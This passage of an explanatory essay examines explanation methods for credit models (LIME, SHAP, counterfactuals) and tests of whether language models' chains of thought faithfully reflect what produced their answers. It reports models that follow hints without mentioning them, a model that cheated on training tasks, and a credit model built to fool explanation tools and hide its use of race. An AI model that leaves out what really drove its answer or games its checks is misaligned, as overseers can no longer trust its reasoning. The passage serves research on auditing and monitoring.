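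Recent comparisons on data in tables mostly support her. The strongest readable competitor is often Microsoft Research's Explainable Boosting Machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes how this model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, or column of the table, so the sum that produces the score also explains it exactly. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets, using the same ranking score as Zech and colleagues' X-ray study. The Explainable Boosting Machine averaged 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. But 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the Explainable Boosting Machine did especially well on those. On the 24 real datasets, its average works out at about 0.908, against 0.909 for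 LightGBM, so the two perform almost equally well there.

Other readable models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1, giving every class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression, the traditional tool of credit scoring, scored 0.701 and XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224 and XGBoost 0.638. A new kind of neural network, designed so that people can read the features it computes, scored 0.634 on the second dataset, but on a third it scored 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942.

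So a bank should test several readable models before it decides that it needs a black box. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This testing takes time, however. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) evaluates sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to keep the model small take significantly longer to train.

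The main objection to Rudin concerns images and text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) holds that deep neural networks are generally best where data are plentiful, although boosted trees usually beat them on tabular data. A short formula over pixels would explain very little, because a pixel, unlike an income, means nothing by itself.

Rudin answers with a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and it classifies the bird by adding up such similarities. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, makes the same claim for the hardest image benchmarks. This is only a partial answer, because a person can see which two heads the network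 matched but not why it rated them as similar, which is still computed by many unreadable layers. For open-ended text, no readable model is known to perform as well as a large language model.

### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

Rudin's case is strongest for tables of loan data, but a lender may still have a black box, perhaps because it bought its scores from a supplier. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out in its White Paper 116 that such a lender has trouble recognizing and correcting a wrong score. Three post-hoc methods are common for explaining a black box's scores.

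Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's row, for instance with slightly more income or one default fewer.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant.
4. Fit a linear formula to the scores and present its coefficients as the explanation.

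Tajouri and colleagues imagine an applicant aged 30 with an income of 1,000, a poor credit history and two recent defaults. LIME produces the formula 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age, which suggests that the defaults were the main reason for the refusal. How far to believe this depends on how well the formula fits, so the coefficients are hard to interpret without a measure of fit. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the average squared difference between the formula's scores and the black box's scores for the copies.

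SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project among its members. SHAP starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order of switching, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. For feature i, this gives

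φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a group of features without i, and v(S) is the score after switching only the features in S. The sum runs over every possible S, and the last bracket is the change in score from switching i next. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Twenty features have more than a million possible groups, so software usually samples the groups or uses shortcuts specific to a type of model.

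The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. In another example from Tajouri and colleagues, the applicant has a low income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. The average score is 0.4. Her income adds 0.2, her defaults add 0.3 and her job subtracts 0.1:

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

Her score is above the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses her. Tajouri and colleagues call the 0.4 a "base approval score", but the model estimates the risk of default, so a higher number counts against her. Her score would not necessarily have been 0.5 without the defaults, because 0.3 is an average over many orders, and in some of them the model's input combined her defaults with somebody else's income.

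A counterfactual explanation answers the question about her defaults more directly. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in 2017. A program searches for the row most similar to the applicant's for which the model would reach a different decision, and reports what would have to change. Measuring similarity requires a distance that puts money, years and the other features on a common scale. Freiesleben and colleagues use a simple version that changes one feature at a time, tries every value of that feature in the data, and keeps the smallest change that reverses the decision.

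Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately bad model, a decision tree allowed to grow without limit, on a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records. It refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. A model that refuses a loan for being slightly too small is probably a bad one. The tree was right on 68% of the test cases, while approving everybody would have been right on about 70%. A tree with at most three levels of questions, which is short enough to read, was right on 73%.

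A counterfactual can be accurate and still be of little use to the applicant. Górski gives the example of telling someone that the bank would have approved him if he were 50 or younger, when he might have been able to cancel a few credit cards. Rudin doubts that software can choose the right advice even among actions the applicant could take. One applicant would find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and save more, another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. The bank rarely knows which is easier for a particular applicant, and the applicant may not know until she tries.

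### Two models with the same attributions

Suppose a bank looks only at whether an applicant has a low income and whether she has defaulted before. It is considering two models. The AND model refuses an applicant only if both are true, while the OR model refuses her if either is true.

| Applicant | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and defaults | Refuses | Refuses |
| Low income only | Approves | Refuses |
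| Defaults only | Approves | Refuses |
| Neither | Approves | Approves |

The AND model refuses applicants who have both a low income and defaults, while the OR model refuses applicants who have either. Anna has both, so both models refuse her. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the SHAP baseline is an applicant with neither problem. SHAP switches the features from the baseline's values to Anna's and averages each feature's effect over the two possible orders. Under the AND model, switching income first changes nothing, and switching it after the defaults changes the output from 0 to 1, so income contributes (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Under the OR model, switching income first changes the output from 0 to 1, and switching it after the defaults changes nothing, so income contributes (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for defaults under each model. SHAP therefore gives Anna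 the same explanation for both models, attributing half of the refusal to income and half to defaults.

To avoid another refusal, she needs to solve only one of her problems if the bank uses the AND model, but all of them if it uses the OR model.

SHAP's output is correct here, since it divides the refusal fairly between two features, but the division doesn't show how the features combine. LIME can give the same result. If it weights the four possible applicants equally, it fits a coefficient of 0.5 to each feature under both models, and only the constant in its formula differs.

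Other choices do distinguish the models. If half of all applicants have a low income and, independently, half have defaults, SHAP measured against the average applicant gives each factor 0.375 under the AND model and 0.125 under the OR model. But Anna would have to know how to interpret those numbers. A term for the interaction between the features is more informative. It equals the output with both problems, minus the two outputs with only one problem, plus the output with neither. This is 1 for the AND model and −1 for the OR model.

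A counterfactual also works. It would show that Anna needs to change only one of the two things under the AND model, but both under the OR model. However, a bank that reported only one counterfactual for the AND model might leave out the change she would find easier.

Readable models don't remove the problem entirely. Rudin describes one that refuses a loan if any rule on a list applies, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". She says the list could contain hundreds of rules, and the bank would need to show a client only one that applied. That rule is enough to explain the refusal. But if two rules apply, the client is in Anna's position with the OR model, and fixing the problem she knows about won't get her the loan.

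### Disagreement, instability and selection

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same applicant. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and most had run into this at work. They tended to resolve it with rules of thumb, such as trusting their favorite method.

LIME and SHAP can disagree about an input and both be accurate, because they measure different things. Freiesleben and colleagues use a tiny invented model with a single input, which one can think of as income on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's estimate of the chance of repayment climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as income rises to 0.5, then falls steadily back to 0. For an applicant at 0.6, the estimate is 0.8. LIME measures what a little more income would do to that estimate. It fits a line with a slope of −2,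 so income counts against her. SHAP measures how her income compares with other people's. If applicants are spread evenly along the scale, the average estimate is 0.5, so SHAP gives her income a contribution of +0.3 and it counts in her favour.

Explanations of the same model can be unstable. Applicants at 0.48 and 0.52 receive the same estimate, 0.96. LIME gives them slopes of +2 and −2 if it uses only their closest neighbours, but a slope of 0 for both if it weights the whole scale equally. LIME also draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can differ. An engineer can detect this instability by repeating the analysis with new random copies and different neighbourhood sizes. If a coefficient changes sign, she should not report it as the reason for the refusal.

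A stable attribution can still mislead people about the world, because a good model may have a reason to use a feature unrelated to what it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) describes the common hope that attributions will help people validate a model, so that a radiologist would trust a cancer diagnosis based on tissue she also found suspicious and reject a model that relied on features unrelated to cancer. But suppose everyone's card debt rises in December. A credit model that subtracts the seasonal rise will judge December applicants more accurately, and an attribution method will correctly give weight to the month, even though people who apply in December are no more likely to default than anyone else. A reviewer who removed the month because it seemed irrelevant would make the model less accurate.

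Because many different explanations of a score are defensible, a bank that has something to hide can choose among them. It can try several methods, neighbourhoods and baselines, and publish the version in which an applicant's postcode matters least. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues automated this kind of selection in *Fairwashing* (2019). Their program searched for short lists of rules that agreed closely with an unfair model but treated groups of people more equally than the model did. A company could then rationalise its model's decisions by presenting the rules as an account of how the model worked.

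A company can also design the model to deceive the explanation method. LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on artificial rows, many of which do not resemble any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such rows. They built a model that based its decisions on race when a row looked real and on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations mostly attributed the decisions to the harmless feature.

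An auditor can guard against both tricks by testing the model instead of reading its explanations. Comparing refusal rates between groups of real applicants would expose a model that decides by race. Changing only the race in real applicants' records would help show that race caused the difference, provided the altered records still look real. Both tests require the bank to give the auditor access to the model it actually uses.

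### Whether the refusal was wrong

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, proves that some of these limits hold in general. It considers methods whose contributions add up to the output, as SHAP's do. If a model may take a wide enough range of forms, such a method can be no better than guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. The applicant with an income of 0.6 is a small example, since her income has a positive contribution but a higher income would lower her estimate.

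*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model could be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative to someone who knows beforehand only that the model is some decision tree. Similarly, even if Anna knew that the bank used either the AND model or the OR model, she could not tell which from her attributions.

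These results concern what people can learn about the model, but Anna may be more interested in whether the bank was wrong to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called Anchors can help answer that question. They call a decision epistemically correct if the bank would still have made it had it known the true chance that people with the applicant's details repay. A refusal can be correct in this sense even if that applicant would have repaid. They also assume, in the applicant's favour, that her intuitions about lending are right.

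A counterfactual may show that the model would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant. If the small difference between them has no bearing on the right decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which. In the one-input example, suppose the true chance of repayment equals income, so the bank should approve everyone at 0.5 or above. The model instead approves people between about 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2 but would approve her at 0.26. (Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25, which falls exactly on the boundary.) The model is right to refuse her at 0.2, and its error is that it would approve someone at 0.26.

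The result for LIME is weaker still. Suppose that a higher income never really lowers the chance of repayment, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the altered copies all lie close to the applicant, that their features vary independently, and that LIME's formula fits the model well enough for its average squared error to be smaller than the variance of the income term. They prove that the model's estimates must then be wrong somewhere near the applicant. Of all the curves that never fall, the closest to LIME's falling line is a flat one, and its average squared error from that line is exactly the variance of the income term. The model is closer to the line than that, so it cannot have the true shape. But wrong estimates need not produce wrong decisions. At an income of 0.6, LIME's slope of −2 shows that the model has the relationship backwards,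 yet the model correctly approves everybody between 0.5 and 0.7.

Anchors looks for a few conditions, such as a weak current account and a loan of more than 31 months, that are enough to keep the model's decision the same in nearly all similar cases. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a conflict between such a rule and a correct human rule again proves only that the model is wrong in some similar case. This part is less convincing, because if a correct rule establishes that the bank ought to approve this applicant, then its refusal was wrong, and she doesn't need Anchors to prove it. Their counterexample avoids this conclusion because its human rule covers similar applicants but not this one.

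The theorems do not cover SHAP, although Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to fall short too. The theorems also do not show that explanations are useless to someone who suspects a mistake. An error on a similar input is a reason to look further, but most models make errors on some inputs.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the decision. One comes from the Rashomon set, which is also why Rudin expected readable models. The bank can retrain its model many times, varying partly arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that start the training. If 30 of 100 equally defensible models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, provided her data are accurate. This test applies to a readable model too, because it is only one member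 of the set. Even if all 100 models agree, they could still be wrong, since they learned from the same data.

The applicant may also find that the bank has the wrong facts, such as a court judgment against somebody else with her name. If the model would have approved her on the correct facts, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. To check whether it would have, she needs to see the data the bank used and try the model on other values. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, likewise proposes letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Anna could find out whether she faced the AND model or the OR model with a single try, by removing the defaults.

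Finally, she can offer evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the bank makes the best possible use of its information, additional evidence cannot increase its expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the bank rarely has a model that can use the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the contract reduces her risk enough to justify the loan.

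## Testing whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer

A bank's scoring model outputs only a number, so someone else has to explain it. A language model often writes a chain of thought before its answer, which provides a candidate explanation. Suppose a hospital gives a model a patient's notes and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The chain of thought discusses her fever, cough and blood count, and the answer is "pneumonia". But the notes also contain a line from her family doctor, "I suspect pneumonia", which the chain of thought never mentions. The answer may have depended on the findings in the chain of thought, on the doctor's guess or on both.

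Nobody can tell just by reading a model's written reasoning whether it produced the answer, so researchers run experiments. They either add a clue to the question, such as a doctor's guess, or edit the reasoning.

### The hint test

The hint test usually works on multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Pick a different option and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
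3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Read the chain of thought from the second run and decide whether it gives the hint as a reason for the answer.
5. Divide the number of chains that do so by the number of questions kept.

Researchers normally use a second language model, called the judge, for the fourth step. It has to separate chains that rely on the hint from those that only mention it, such as a chain that solves the problem and then notes that the professor agrees.

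Chance is another complication. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may change its answer when someone simply asks again. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, corrected for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They divided the raw rate by a factor α, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes as an allowance for answers that flipped by chance:

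normalised rate = F / α, up to a maximum of 1

α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) × p]

F is the raw rate from the fifth step. The model switches to the hinted option on a share p of the questions, and to some other option on a share q. With n options, n − 2 are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If random switches spread evenly, the model switches to each of these options on a share q/(n − 2) of the questions, and should switch to the hinted option by chance equally often. Dividing q/(n − 2) by p gives the share of switches to the hinted option that chance explains, and α is one minus that share.

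Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. After the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the other two options on 40, so p is 0.20 and q is 0.04. Chance accounts for switches to the hinted option on about 0.04/2 = 0.02 of the questions, or 20 of the 200 switches, so α is 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.9. If 45 of the 200 chains mention the hint, the raw rate is 22.5% and the normalised rate is 0.225/0.9 = 25%, which equals 45 divided by the 180 switches that the hint probably caused.

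### From Turpin to the system cards

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put solved examples before each question and reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was in the same position. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for the new question too, and never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. When the pattern led a model to a wrong answer, the model wrote a detailed argument for it.

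Those models are now old, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. Chen and colleagues tested two that had been, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models six kinds of hint about the answer, from a user's opinion to leaked grading code, and made some of the hints deliberately wrong. Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, the rates fell to 20% and 29% when the hints involved something potentially harmful, and they were also lower on harder questions.

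Anthropic soon reported a problem with the test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing its tests of the model, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the model used hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings "essentially not at all". If a model never follows a hint, the third step leaves no questions to count. Anthropic stated in later system cards that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning, because its best ones relied on misbehaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed.

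A 2026 replication contradicted those statements. A human researcher designed the experiments, and an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them on thirty models: ten Claude models, fourteen GPT and Gemini models, and six models with openly available weights. All thirty followed wrong hints at least some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, but much more often than "essentially not at all".

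The effect varied widely with the kind of hint. Leaked grading code affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers the most, while a user's wrong opinion had almost no effect. Another hint used ten solved examples with a small black square beside each right answer, followed by a new question with the square beside a wrong option. The model followed the square on 24% of the eligible questions. A laboratory that tested only users' opinions could easily have concluded that hints no longer changed the model's answers.

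The models followed right hints more often than wrong ones, but their written reasoning mentioned the wrong ones more often. This was true of all thirty models, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because right hints are counted only on questions that the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without help. Chen's formula doesn't correct for this because it treats random switches as spread evenly over the options.

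Suppose a model gets 100 four-option questions wrong. With right hints, it switches to the right answer on 50 of them and to another wrong answer on 6. The formula attributes 3 of the 50 switches to chance, leaving 47. But if the model would have corrected itself on 20 questions without hints, the hints caused only 30 switches. If 15 chains mention the hint, the formula gives 15/47, or about 32%, while the rate among the 30 switches caused by hints is 50%.

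To check how much this mattered, the replication tested each model on these questions five times without a hint and dropped any that the model ever got right. That removed about 41% of the questions and reduced the median gap to 19 points, but every model still had a gap. The figures for right hints remain noisy because capable models get few questions wrong. Most models had between 14 and 63 eligible questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

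*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier test with a similar result. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the pattern holds in hospitals, the model's written reasoning is least likely to mention the family doctor's guess when the guess is right. The hospital would then overestimate how well the model can diagnose patients whose notes contain no such guess.

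### Different judges, different rates

In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its written reasoning mentioned the hints far more often. A second company's copy of the model gave similar results, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the difference from Chen's results.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of judge model. Claude Opus 4.8 counted many more of DeepSeek-R1's chains as faithful than Claude 3 Opus did, and Claude 3 Opus's rate was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published. Without a set of correct labels, nobody can say which judge was right. The replication also used newly written instructions for the judge, because Chen and colleagues had not published theirs word for word.

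One of the disputed cases was a question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, understands that she will die without it, and has no signs of depression. Leaked grading code marked a wrong option as correct, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. DeepSeek-R1's chain mentioned the code several times, but it argued repeatedly that the doctors should respect her refusal and ended by choosing to do so. The response after the chain recommended a guardian instead, citing oversight and due process without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 counted the case as faithful because the chain referred to the code and the answer then changed to match it. Claude 3 Opus counted it as unfaithful because the chain had argued against relying on the code. The reasons given to a doctor who read only the final response would almost certainly have been a rationalisation.

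Other researchers have found different rates for DeepSeek-R1. Barez and colleagues report that James Chua and Owain Evans found that it mentioned the hint in 59% of cases. Young tested it and eleven other open-weight models on 498 questions, and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. His hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made the model more likely to mention them. He did not correct for chance, but that cannot explain his higher rate, because the correction divides by α, which can only raise a rate.

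Across the twelve models Young tested, the rate at which the written reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost no relation to model size. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers to only 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

Young applied two classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the hint. The other classifier put the rate at 82.6%. It first searched for telltale words, then sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three models. On hints attributed to a professor, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a word search also counts chains that mention the professor only to dismiss the hint. Anyone reporting a rate from a hint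 test should therefore include the judge and its instructions, and have people label a sample of the same chains.

Many users never see the chain. Young searched the chains and the final answers separately for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint.

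For many newer models, even researchers can see only a summary of the chain. The replication had to judge all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models by their summaries. The latest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often, and their summaries rarely mentioned the hints. But the summaries may have left out mentions that were in the full chains, so their rates are not comparable with those of models whose chains are public. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

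### The editing test

A hint test can show that a chain left something out. It doesn't show whether the steps in the chain had any effect on the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by editing the chains of a large language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains for each question, with an average length of four sentences, and made four kinds of edit:

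- They cut the chain short after each sentence, starting with no sentences at all, and asked for the answer each time. If the model gives the same answer without the chain, the chain probably did not determine it.
- They replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its own reasoning.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and let the original model continue. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.
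- They replaced the whole chain with dots. If accuracy is as high as with the real chain, the benefit comes from extra computation and not from the reasoning in the text.

In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its chain of reasoning. The question described a fictional population in which 30% own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and reached the correct option, 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then changed the 24% in the chain to 20%. The model continued from the mistake, calculated 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% was not an option. The researchers describe 4.67% as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer.

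To summarise the first two edits, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original chain it had, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the chain. The results for five of the eight sets were:

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
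|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic from a civil-service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, so the science answers mostly didn't depend on it. A chain can also influence answers without improving them much. The logic questions had the second-highest scores for influence, but the chains raised accuracy on them by only about one point.

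Rewording barely changed accuracy, and dots did not improve it. Both results suggest the model was using the ordinary meaning of the text. The result for dots may not hold for other models, because Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which suitably trained models solved more problems when researchers added meaningless filler.

Neither outcome of an edit is conclusive. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the deleted step or reached the answer another way. Barez and colleagues give the example of √144, which a model might calculate or recall. If the answer changes, the step may have mattered, or the edited text may have been so unlike the model's normal output that the model behaved erratically. The change may also depend on a single line, because the model almost always states its conclusion near the end of the chain and can copy it from there.

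Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. Researchers have since begun to compare chains of thought with a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. People outside the company that runs a model may be unable to run even the editing test, which requires the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an altered copy.

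### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing one can change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on something else. The chain must be complete, meaning it includes every important cause, though not every computation. It must also be sound, following proper standards of reasoning such as logic.

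They illustrate the second condition with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 centimetres. A model that adds the sides gets a perimeter of 30. If the prompt includes a false statement that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy that figure into its last step without mentioning where it came from.

The fourth condition, soundness, does not belong with the others, because a faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not strictly required.

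They also examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 217 relied on the chains as accounts of what models compute. Of these, 186 did so in their methods, for instance by reading chains to diagnose errors, and 31 to argue that a system was safe or ready to use. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, with additional checks for medicine and two other high-stakes fields. The count does not measure how often the chains in those papers were unfaithful.

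In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that no readable text can cover everything a model computes, so a chain that omits a hint is incomplete but may still correctly describe the part of the process it covers. They claim only that a missing hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

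In their own hint tests on three fairly small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful. When they replaced those chains with dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Some chains that omitted the hint had therefore still affected the answer.

Next, they tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 chains for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If n chains remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k chains includes at least one mention is

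faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For a hint attributed to a professor, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. For hints hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, more chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava infer that the chains omit the professor largely for lack of room, and that the other two hints produce genuine unfaithfulness.

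The measure cannot support that inference. If 2 of 20 chains mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@10 is about 76%, although no chain has become more informative and a doctor normally reads only one. The difference between hints could also come from different starting rates alone. A hint that each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning will appear at least once in 16 chains about 81% of the time, while one with a 0.1% chance will appear only 1.6% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also generated more chains rather than longer ones, so they did not test whether lack of room caused the omissions.

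Their third experiment is more persuasive. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.10 when it has the plain question and the chain it wrote for that question. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the same chain raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Keeping the plain question but using the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.45. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models, even when the chain didn't mention the professor.

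A chain can therefore help cause the answer while leaving out what caused the chain, just as the stocking shoppers may have given a real reason but missed the effect of position. Zaman and Srivastava are right that such a chain isn't just an afterthought. But the hint test keeps only the cases in which the answer changed to match the hint, and apart from chance switches, the model changed its answer because of the hint. Someone who asks why the answer was C and not A needs to know that. Barez and colleagues' paper includes completeness in its definition of faithfulness, so omitting the hint is a failure by that definition. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* also treats incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. Much of this dispute is about what "faithfulness" means, and both sides recommend combining hint tests with tests of whether the chain affects the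 answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's experiments also show that the measurements are fragile. By their own reading, their judge found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the chains it selected mentioned it. Their findings about whether chains affected answers held when they repeated the tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

### Reasoning that the model cannot skip

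A chain of thought is better evidence of what produced an answer when the model needed it to reach the answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than that computation allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. An error in one of those results will then tend to spread to the answer, as it did with the televisions. If the model can answer at once, the answer need not depend on the chain's content.

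Lanham and colleagues gave models of different sizes sums with between 2 and 16 numbers. The easier the sum and the larger the model, the more often the answer was the same with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than one with 175 billion. A model's successor may not need the reasoning that the model needed, so a team that upgrades its model has to repeat the test.

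The simplest check is to run the same questions with and without a chain of thought. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 dosage problems right with a chain and 20 right without one. At most 20 of the 90 could have been right without the chain, so at least 70 depended on having it. If the model gets 88 right without a chain, that minimum falls to 2. This comparison shows whether having a chain mattered, but not whether its meaning did, so the team should also insert mistakes into the chain and reword it. Barez and colleagues cite models that performed about as well after training on random or corrupted reasoning as after training on correct reasoning.

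Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, and that people should assess faithfulness task by task. They add that an incomplete chain can still help people catch misconduct, because some harmful plans are too complicated for a model to carry out without writing them down. In one study they cite, a model's chains showed that it was cheating on its training tasks.

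The argument from necessity also helps explain the low rates in hint tests. A hint that gives away the answer makes the rest of the reasoning optional, and it saves the most work on the hardest questions, where Chen and colleagues found the lowest rates. Hint tests therefore provide little evidence about written reasoning on hard problems that contain no clue to the answer. But real documents often contain clues, such as the family doctor's guess.

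The hospital can delete that line from the notes and run the model several times with each version to allow for chance. If the diagnosis usually changes, it depended on the guess, and a chain that discusses only the symptoms is an incomplete explanation. If the diagnosis stays the same, the hospital can ask the model for a diagnosis without a chain, to see whether the diagnosis depended on the reasoning about fever, cough and blood count.

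## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model does next

The hospital could test the family doctor's guess because someone suspected that it mattered. Without such a suspicion, an observer can still use the model's explanation to devise a test. Suppose a model answers that a patient probably has heart disease and gives his age as the reason. If the answer depended on his age, the model should answer differently for at least some younger but otherwise similar patients. The observer can use the explanation to predict the model's answers for such patients, then run the model and compare.

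### A reason covers more than one case

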